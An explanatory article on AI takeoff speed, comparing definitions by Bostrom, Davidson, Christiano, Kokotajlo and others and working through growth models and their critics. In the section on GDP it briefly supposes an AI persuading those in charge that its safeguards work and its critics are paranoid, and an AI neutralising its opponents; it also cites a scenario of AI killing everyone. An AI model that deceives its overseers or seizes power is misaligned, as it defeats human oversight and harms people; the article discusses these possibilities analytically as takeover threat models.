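# AI takeoff speed: fast, moderate and slow transitions past human-level AI, and the feedback loops behind them

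## The question and the growth curves behind it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long that transition takes. Writers on the subject have considered durations from minutes to centuries, and some expect no takeoff at all. The speed depends mostly on how well AI can do the work of improving AI and how much harder that work gets once researchers have used up the easy gains.

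AI companies have already begun to hand research and development work over to AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) relay figures from the AI developer Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

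### Good's argument and Bostrom's three durations

The classic argument for a takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. From this Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper of Good's, and before that to Alan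 Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument has an implicit step, which is that the process has to repeat, with each machine designing a better successor. Repetition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine has ability 1, its successor has 1.5, the next 1.75 and the next 1.875, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 2. The argument also doesn't specify how quickly the generations follow one another, so it is consistent with a new one every week or every decade.

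The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of time directly in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* phrases it, the question is how long it will take, once human-level general machine intelligence exists, for a machine to become radically superintelligent. Bostrom sorted the possible answers into three:

- a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
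- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

These are lengths of ordinary clock time, as Barnett (2020) notes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Bostrom counts a takeoff as complete only when a system's intelligence is vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. A takeoff of three weeks falls into none of his bands. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

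Speed matters because it determines how much time people have to notice what is happening and respond. A slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let developers test a series of gradually stronger systems; a takeoff of a few days would allow neither. Chan and colleagues add that some defences can't speed up as much as the threats they counter. AI might accelerate the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Speed also changes how much a lead matters. If two developers are six months apart on the same path and capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, applies this to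 military power. If a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, she argues, the country in front could probably impose its will on everyone else.

### Feedback loops and doubling times

Most of these scenarios are driven by a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, and the improved AI helps more. In a simple numerical example of this loop, software quality, A, starts at 1, and each round of research takes six months. A measures how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do.

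Suppose people do all the research and add 0.5 to A in every six-month round. Over two years A goes 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3. Now suppose AI does the research, so each round adds half of A's current value. A goes 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1. The two cases are identical after the first round and still close after the second, but after five years the first has reached 6 and the second about 58.

A feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to matter. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. Google's staff use search, so the improvement speeds up their work, including work on search itself. But if they spend 0.5% of their hours searching, it saves 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also drove its employees to work, fed them and organised their thoughts, a 10% gain in all of those at once might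 make the staff nearly 10% more productive. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own efforts become the main source of its further improvement. How close AI is to crossover is a separate question from what happens afterwards.

The pace of a loop is usually given as its doubling time, the time A takes to double. This depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes, and the gain, which is the factor by which one trip multiplies A. The formula is doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(gain). In the example above, six months divided by log₂(1.5) is about ten months. Different loops can have the same doubling time. Ord compares a loop that takes one second and doubles A with one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

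Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, but the doubling time can change. Ord recounts an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, when computing speeds were doubling at a steady rate. In the example, AI takes over the research behind those doublings and runs on the chips it improves. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The series sums to four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

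### One equation and its regimes

A single equation covers all of these cases, and it appears throughout the recent literature:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the current speed at which A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p (r in some papers) measures how strongly the level of A feeds into further progress. In their models, economists derive p from how far extra research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When A doubles, the speed of progress changes by a factor of 2^p. With p = 0 the speed stays the same, because better AI doesn't contribute to further progress. With p = 1 it doubles, and with p = 2 it quadruples.

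It follows that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, because it adds twice as much to A while A grows 2^p times as fast. The table applies this rule to five values of p. In every row, A starts at 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| p | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Ten doublings (A ≈ 1,000) | Twenty doublings (A ≈ 1 million) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
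| 0 | 2 years | 8 years | 1,023 years | about 1 million years | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 75 years | about 2,470 years | none |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 4.2 months | 3.31 years | 3.41 years | 3.41 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 months | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | 2 years |

For p below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. For p between 0 and 1, growth is still faster than linear. At p = 0.5, for example, A rises with the square of time. At p = 0, growth is linear. For p below 0, progress slows as A rises, and the curve flattens.

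At p = 1 the two effects balance and growth is exponential.

For p above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve is a hyperbola that passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is called singular growth. Solomonoff's example is the case p = 2. As p rises above 1, this equation goes directly from exponential to singular growth, but other equations have solutions that outgrow every exponential without reaching a singularity.

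Small differences in p have large effects. The rows for p = 0.5 and p = 1.5 are equally far from the exponential row, but the same growth takes 75 years at 0.5 and a little over three years at 1.5.

Chan and colleagues work through a case where p is about 1.39, assuming that AI does all AI research and that neither computing power nor data limits it. A is again software quality. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast better software reduces the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings take about 17 months, after which A is about 500 times its starting value and progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

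### What a singularity in a model means

If that last series continued forever, it would sum to about 19 months. After the first nine doublings, infinitely many more would have to fit into less than two months. Chan and colleagues don't believe this part of their model. They write that infinite progress in finite time is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast.

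The introductory site AISafety.info describes several older uses of "technological singularity", which variously stress the acceleration of technology, self-improving machines, or the impossibility of knowing what a far superior mind would do. In a growth model, "singularity" means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote, so A exceeds any given number before a fixed date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real AI to follow the curve all the way up. The model must have stopped applying by the date of the asymptote, because something it leaves out has become dominant.

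The model can still be useful up to then. Exponential growth describes many animal populations well until they begin to run out of room. The important quantity is the level A reaches before the equation fails. In the row for p = 1.5, suppose some limit stops the process at A = 1,000. The singularity never happens, but the equation is wrong only for about the last five weeks of a 41-month run, after A has already grown a thousandfold. Someone who expects the process to stall at A = 3 still disagrees substantially with someone who expects it to stall at 1,000, though both can agree that A will never become infinite.

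A few measures really could reach infinity, but the result would be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. A system that fails once in 10 tasks is 90% reliable, one that fails once in 100 is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If the mean time between failures reached infinity on some date, reliability would reach 100%. The system would do those particular tasks without error, but it might be no good at anything else.

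### Length and shape

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by duration, while growth models sort them by the shape of the curve, which can be exponential, super-exponential without a singularity, or singular. A takeoff's duration does not determine its shape, or the reverse. In the table, the first doubling takes a year only because k was chosen to make it so. If it took a day instead, exponential growth would raise A a thousandfold in ten days. If it took twenty years, singular growth with p = 2 would need about forty years for the same rise. The exponential takeoff is far faster over this range, though a thousandfold rise may not cover the whole distance from human level to Bostrom's finishing line.

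A speedup can be drastic even if the growth curve keeps its shape. Ord imagines AI that makes research ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the curve. Each calendar year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

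## Duration, smoothness and economic effect: three things called takeoff speed

Bostrom classifies takeoffs as fast, moderate or slow by how long they take. Other writers use "takeoff speed" to mean how smoothly AI capability rises, or how much AI speeds up the economy before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. A scenario can be fast by one measure and slow by another, so people who expect the same events may disagree about whether to call the takeoff slow.

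### Duration between milestones

Writers often don't say exactly when a takeoff starts or ends, which makes its duration hard to pin down. AI Impacts, a group that researches questions about the future of AI, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level.

Tom Davidson, who worked on the question at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose milestones that are easier to pin down. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do 100% of them. Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten that tasks are weighted by economic value and that "could" refers only to whether the AI is intelligent enough. Companies may still have to adapt it to a particular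 job or supply it with machinery, such as a robot to fix pipes.

The period Davidson measures ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, because an AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional is already at human level. Suppose AI takes three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%, which is close to Davidson's central forecast, and another six months to become superintelligent. The takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's measure and about six months by Bostrom's.

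The length of a takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson expects a longer takeoff when he counts only AI research and development tasks, because he expects AI to automate these before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it would already be doing much of the work of improving AI, so the remaining progress would come quickly. For example, if AI could do 20% of AI research in 2027 and all of it in 2031, but 20% of all economic tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2032, the takeoff would last four years measured by AI research and two years measured by the whole economy.

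### Smoothness, and the trouble with "slow"

A rise from 20% to 100% over three years could come from steady monthly gains or from a long wait at 20% followed by one breakthrough. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in capability, well above the previous trend. The curve doesn't have to be mathematically discontinuous.

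A rise without any such jump can still be extremely steep. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. He used to call the kind of scenario that Davidson models a "slow takeoff", but came to agree with Davidson that the term is a misnomer.

The LessWrong writer Raemon objects to the term more strongly in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who popularised the term, meant a smooth one. The two meanings were easy to confuse because Christiano also expected powerful AI to arrive relatively late. Raemon worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do, and proposes "smooth"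 and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

Raemon also suspects that a smooth takeoff would, on average, finish sooner than a sharp one, because each generation of AI would help build the next. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

Alexander also draws a gradual takeoff and a sudden one on the same axes, with the gradual curve higher at every point. Christiano had made much the same argument under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, disputes it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated exchange between the two. He argues that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach isn't fixed, because it depends on how AI capability grows. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to climb a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the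 top later.

A numerical example shows why they disagree. Suppose capability stands at 1 in 2026. In a smooth world it doubles every year and reaches 64 in 2032. In a sharp world it stays at 1 until a breakthrough lifts it to 64 within a week. If the breakthrough comes in 2032, the smooth world is ahead until then. If it comes in 2028, the smooth world has only reached 4 and stays behind until 2032. The smoothness of a takeoff doesn't determine when the breakthrough would otherwise have come, so the claim that slower means faster is partly about dates and needs a separate argument, such as Raemon's point about AI helping along the way.

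Smoothness doesn't determine duration either. Suppose the first AI capable of transforming the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and a superintelligence takes 10³⁴. If developers expand their largest training runs a little more than threefold each year, the two systems arrive about a year apart, even though capability rises smoothly with computing power. Conversely, a single insight could take AI from well below human level to human level overnight, but further improvements might be so hard that superintelligence took another forty years, which would be a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Stating the expected unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff", avoids much of the confusion.

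### Christiano's doubling test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) formally defines a slow takeoff by world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The definition doesn't mention calendar dates or a curve of AI capability. Christiano expects the same order for other pairs of doublings, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

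Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Suppose annual growth runs 3%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and then 100%, which doubles output in a single year. Over the four years before that doubling, output rises by a factor of 2.1, so this takeoff is slow, though it would still amaze an economist today. If growth instead runs 3%, 3%, 3%, 10% and then 100%, output rises by only 20% over the four years before the doubling, and the takeoff is fast.

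Christiano gives two main reasons for looking at economic output. First, very powerful AI would have many consequences, including large military advantages, and much faster economic growth is a simple indicator of the rest. Second, output helps show what the world will be like when the most powerful systems appear. He expects progress to be continuous, so AI that can produce 50% annual growth should come before AI that can produce 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. By the time anyone builds the stronger system, the weaker one will have visibly changed the world and people will probably be alarmed. They would be making decisions about AI in a very different setting than if a superintelligence arrived in an otherwise ordinary year.

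Another advantage of the definition is that people can check it against history. AI Impacts looked for periods when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The candidates it found are ancient, including one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

The test can't classify a future in which output never doubles within a single year. An economy that settled permanently at 20% growth, for example, would double only every 3.8 years. Yudkowsky's main scenario is also hard to classify, because he expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth for anyone to record. If the AI's later conversion of the solar system counts as a one-year doubling of output, he is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it.

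### The case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied takeoff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects to using gross domestic product (GDP), national or global, for this purpose. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this and faster economic growth, but possibly through different capabilities and after different delays. He thinks it quite possible that the point of no return comes years before growth speeds up.

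Accelerating the whole economy requires developing new products, building new factories and outcompeting established firms. It probably also requires AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. Gaining political or military power might not require any of this. A system that costs $1 million a day to run could be worthwhile as a political faction's secret adviser. Governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so that little of its work reached the market. Or AI might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards work and that its critics are paranoid, which could be much quicker than transforming the world's industries.

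Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but the Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth accelerated strongly only around 1850. Population estimates make the example less clear. The world's population grew by about 0.08% a year in the two thousand years before 1000 CE, while the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. At least one of the conquering countries was therefore already growing unusually fast before 1700, and Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought.

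He describes two scenarios in which the doubling test gives what he considers the wrong answer. In one, businesses take several years to put new AI to use. During those years, weaker systems become very profitable, small failures give warning of larger ones, and everyone is worried. Further research then moves so quickly that world growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. Christiano's test classifies this takeoff as fast, even though people had years to see it coming.

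In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opponents. It is too expensive to transform the economy immediately, so economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, although the events that mattered happened quickly.

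Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold before the first potential point of no return: smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, the leading AI systems differ from one another, people are widely aware of the risk, several projects are near the front, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He admits that these conditions are too imprecise to settle a bet, but they describe what people preparing for a takeoff would want to know, whereas GDP is at best indirect evidence of it. Christiano replies that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one appeared. If he is right, Kokotajlo's first scenario becomes much less likely.

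### How fast growth can hide in GDP

Even if companies deploy AI without delay, its effect on GDP can stay small until late because AI output starts from a small base. Suppose AI and people do interchangeable work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year. AI output starts at 0.1 and triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
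|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.3 | 103.3 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 0.9 | 107.0 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 2.7 | 112.0 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 8.1 | 120.7 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 24.3 | 140.2 | 16% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 72.9 | 192.3 | 37% |
| 7 | 123.0 | 218.7 | 341.7 | 78% |
| 8 | 126.7 | 656.1 | 782.8 | 129% |

AI output grows 27-fold over the first three years, but total output is still growing by less than 5% a year, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth in a good year. Four years later, total output is growing by 78% a year.

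This takeoff only just counts as slow by Christiano's test. The first one-year doubling begins about 6.4 years in, when AI output has almost caught up with human output, and total output has grown by a factor of about 2.2 over the preceding four years. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the takeoff is fast, because the one-year doubling begins when AI output is about half of human output and total output has grown by 67% over the preceding four years. Under these assumptions, the line between slow and fast takeoff falls where AI output grows about 3.2-fold a year. AI output follows a smooth exponential on both sides of that line, so the doubling test doesn't measure smoothness either.

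Christiano has done a version of this calculation. He thinks the real economy would probably pass the test by a wider margin, because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what they produce separately. AI would then add noticeably to GDP while people still did most of the work. Critics reply that a fully automated process may have such large advantages that this effect hardly matters. Christiano first put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 30% and later raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability in scenarios close to the dividing line.

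The result also depends on how statisticians value AI's work. Much of it may go into research on better AI, which earns nothing until later. Christiano expects the takeoff to count as slow under some reasonable ways of valuing this research and fast under others. He has also suggested AI revenue as an earlier signal than total GDP, since if takeoff is slow, that revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive.

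Price indices can also hide large differences in how much cheaper AI makes things. Suppose statisticians measure output by how many copies of a fixed basket of goods the world could buy, and half the cost of the basket is for things that AI makes cheaper. If those things become 10 times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of what it did, and measured output rises by a factor of about 1.8. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, measured output rises by a factor of only 2.0, because the other half of the basket costs as much as before.

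### The doubling test in late 2026

World output is not close to doubling in four years, let alone one. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) puts world growth at 3.1% for 2026, and at that rate output takes about 23 years to double. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report on the forecasts, gives growth of 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.4% for 2027.

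Growth should speed up in the leading AI countries before it does worldwide, so national figures are a more sensitive indicator than global ones. US figures show no acceleration so far, and the IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% there in both 2026 and 2027.

AI already affects these numbers. Kurtenbach reports that, according to IMF economists, the AI boom is offsetting the damage from higher oil and gas prices. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. This is spending on the machines that run AI, while Christiano's argument concerns a later stage, when AI does a large share of the world's work. The IMF's forecasts assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

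If the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, output would have to grow by 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. To double in the four years from the start of 2027, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the last three. Someone who expects a one-year doubling of output to begin before 2030 is therefore almost committed to predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if AI capability never makes a sudden jump. The test's result depends on how soon powerful AI arrives as well as on how quickly it improves.

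Takeoff would start at a different time if it were measured by AI research rather than economic growth. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision. One company's figure doesn't establish that AI could do 20% of AI research everywhere, which is when takeoff begins on Davidson's narrower measure. But it suggests that this point has been reached or soon will be, while world growth looks ordinary.

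### Institutions as the limit on AI's effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to keep lagging behind its capabilities, and they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than AI progress will.

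Kapoor and colleagues set out their position on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously someone takes AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. People who emphasise only the potential tend to think superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company chiefs in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing down capabilities. People who emphasise only the obstacles tend to defend existing institutions and want technology to fit around them. The "missing quadrant" of the title is for people who take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think too few people work in it.

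Medicine is their main example. AI may make drug discovery much faster, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation could shorten trials by replacing some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, institutions have some control over the lag between capability and effect.

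The position develops an earlier argument by two of the same researchers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without being anything like a separate species. Economic history gives this comparison some support. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, and that such technologies can even reduce output at first. But people did the restructuring in those cases, so the precedents are weaker evidence about AI that can plan and carry out much of it itself.

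Yudkowsky agrees about the obstacles but draws the opposite conclusion. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he observes that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so designing one in an hour would achieve little. He finds a four-year doubling of output implausible because AI would have to overcome many such barriers, and much reluctance to adopt it, without becoming much more capable itself. He expects these barriers to hold back weaker AI until some system is capable enough to bypass them. Kapoor and colleagues reject the assumption that superintelligence would make such bottlenecks irrelevant. The two sides disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI would still need the cooperation of regulators, companies and the public.

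Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that the usual tests measure progress towards it well. Most of those tests use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly at such tasks, and they see a widening gap between its performance on them and on open-ended work. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. This result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the experiments as models improve.

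If AI research became fully automated but institutions changed slowly, AI could go far beyond human ability in months while world output kept growing at a few per cent a year. Bostrom would call that takeoff moderate. It could also be perfectly smooth, and Christiano's test could not classify it until output doubled within a year.

The table lists the definitions side by side. Kapoor and colleagues don't define a takeoff, so their row gives the rate that concerns them.

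| Source | Definition or yardstick | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to a system far beyond all of humanity combined | Duration, in clock time |
| Davidson, economy-wide | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do 100% | Duration of the approach to full human-level ability |
| Davidson, AI research only | The same interval, counted over AI research and development tasks | Duration of the automation of AI research |
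| Raemon | "Smooth" or "sharp", in place of "slow" or "fast" | Whether capability rises gradually or jumps |
| *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* | Growth rate of the world economy once human-level AI has matured; sudden jumps treated separately | Economic growth after human-level AI |
| Christiano | Slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year | Economic growth before the most explosive phase |
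| Kokotajlo | Slower the more that early warnings, diverse systems, awareness of risk, competing projects and visible upheaval come before the point of no return | How much warning people get, and in what circumstances |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Speed at which people and organisations adapt to AI | Pace of AI's effects on society |

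## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

Writers have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI could jump quickly from human ability to far beyond it. That year, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, now collected in a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Bostrom made the best-known case for a quick transition in 2014, and readers can check much of it with a few lines of algebra.

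### Bostrom: effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's argument rests on one equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's ability by one unit. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until somebody adds assumptions about effort and recalcitrance. Condensed from the reconstruction in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's argument runs:

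1. Once AI reaches human level, improving it further will be no harder than before, and probably easier.
2. Success will attract money and researchers, so more effort will go into the work.
3. Within minutes to years, the system will reach crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself.
4. From then on, the effort will grow along with the system's ability.
5. Recalcitrance won't rise much between crossover and superintelligence.
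6. Human-level AI will therefore become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Bostrom supports the first step by arguing that a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, or its owners could quickly buy it far more hardware. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* replied that developers would already have used such resources on the way to human level. Language models support this reply, since they were trained on much of the public internet while still well below human level. Bostrom also suggests that one last software insight could make everything else work. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that this is possible but objects that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

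The guide describes the third step as the most controversial. More effort doesn't always bring faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply in the early 1980s, after an oil crisis, but the guide reports surprisingly little connection between funding and the usual measures of progress in renewable technologies.

The fourth and fifth steps determine the shape of the growth curve. Let A be the system's ability, for which Bostrom gives no units. He assumes that after crossover the system's effort is proportional to its ability, so the effort is cA for some constant c. In the simpler of his two cases, recalcitrance is a constant, R:

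dA/dt = cA ÷ R

This is the growth equation with p = 1, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69 × R/c. Bostrom's equation doesn't fix R or c, so the doubling time could be an hour or a century.

In the more dramatic case, recalcitrance falls as ability rises, in proportion to 1/A. A system that is twice as able is then twice as easy to improve by one more unit:

dA/dt = cA ÷ (1/A) = cA²

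Now p = 2 and growth is singular. Bostrom considers this case because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that a team working at a constant rate doubles a system's capacity every 18 months through better chips and software. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves each time.

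Suppose the system then joins in, at first contributing as much effort as the team, which carries on as before. The team alone would need 18 months to double A. Together they double it in 7.5 months and raise it to ten times its starting level in 15.5. A reaches a thousand times its starting level less than a day before month 18, where the curve has its vertical asymptote. Thorstad quotes the same figures of 7.5 and 18 months from Bostrom's book.

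### Thorstad: ideas get harder to find

Thorstad replies that sustaining Moore's law took growing effort, not constant effort. Economists have found that the research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Other fields show a similar pattern. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler has fewer fish left to catch. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that, on Bostrom's model, this would rule out even exponential growth.

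If recalcitrance keeps rising as a power of A, then p is indeed below 1. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) works out the case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability. Effort and difficulty then grow together, so A rises in a straight line.

But recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense is the effort needed to add one *unit*, so it can fall even when the effort per doubling rises eighteenfold. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. A doubling at the end took 18 times as much effort as one at the start but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000.

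If the increase is spread evenly over the period, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Growth would be slower than exponential only if each doubling took more than *twice* the effort of the one before, because a system that has doubled in ability also does twice as much work. The table applies this rule to several cases.

| Case | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Recalcitrance per unit | p | Growth |
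|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, falling recalcitrance | The same | Falls as 1/A | 2 | Singular |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 14% more | Falls as 1/A^0.8 | 1.8 | Singular |
| Bostrom, constant recalcitrance | Twice as much | Constant | 1 | Exponential |
| Benthall | Four times as much | Rises in proportion to A | 0 | Linear |

When ability is measured in transistors, the historical evidence refutes neither of Bostrom's cases. It lowers p from 2 to about 1.8 in the singular case, and it makes the assumption of constant recalcitrance look cautious.

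Thorstad also argues that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. Suppose we measure ability by a chess-style rating, and each extra 100 points requires doubling the computing power. Recalcitrance per point then rises exponentially. If the system's effort is only proportional to its rating, both of Bostrom's cases fail, and progress soon becomes very slow.

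Effort probably doesn't work like that, though. A chess rating has no natural zero, so there is no reason to expect a system rated 3,000 to do exactly twice as much research as one rated 1,500. The feedback loop depends on how much research the system gets done, and extra computing power can increase that by allowing more copies to run, even if no copy is any cleverer. A commenter under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, makes the related point that progress can speed up even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, if AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty. Ord gives the condition in the notation of growth economics. If λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, then p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

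Thorstad's objection to exponential growth therefore succeeds only if AI research gets harder fast enough to outweigh the extra work that better AI can do. The history of chips doesn't show whether this is true of AI software, because the returns to software research may be quite different.

His demand that growth be *sustained* is harder to answer with algebra. In the discussion under *Summary*, a reader asked why an intelligence explosion would need to last more than a few days. Thorstad replied that accelerating growth that soon stops is like the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. His paper mentions a 1960 model in which population grew hyperbolically and became infinite in 2026, whereas the actual population is about eight billion. How long growth must last depends on how much growth someone thinks is enough. For a reader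 who would be alarmed by a thousandfold increase in research labour, ten doublings are enough.

Benthall looks for the point where growth would stop. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and lists what a predicting system could improve: the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its starting assumptions and its data. No calculation can be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the hardware allows. A system's starting assumptions by definition precede any learning, so it has no intelligent way to revise them without evidence. Beyond these limits, a system can improve only by getting better hardware or more data from the outside world. These are real limits on self-improvement by software alone, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far above human level they lie. A ceiling a million times higher than today's AI would still allow a long period of singular growth.

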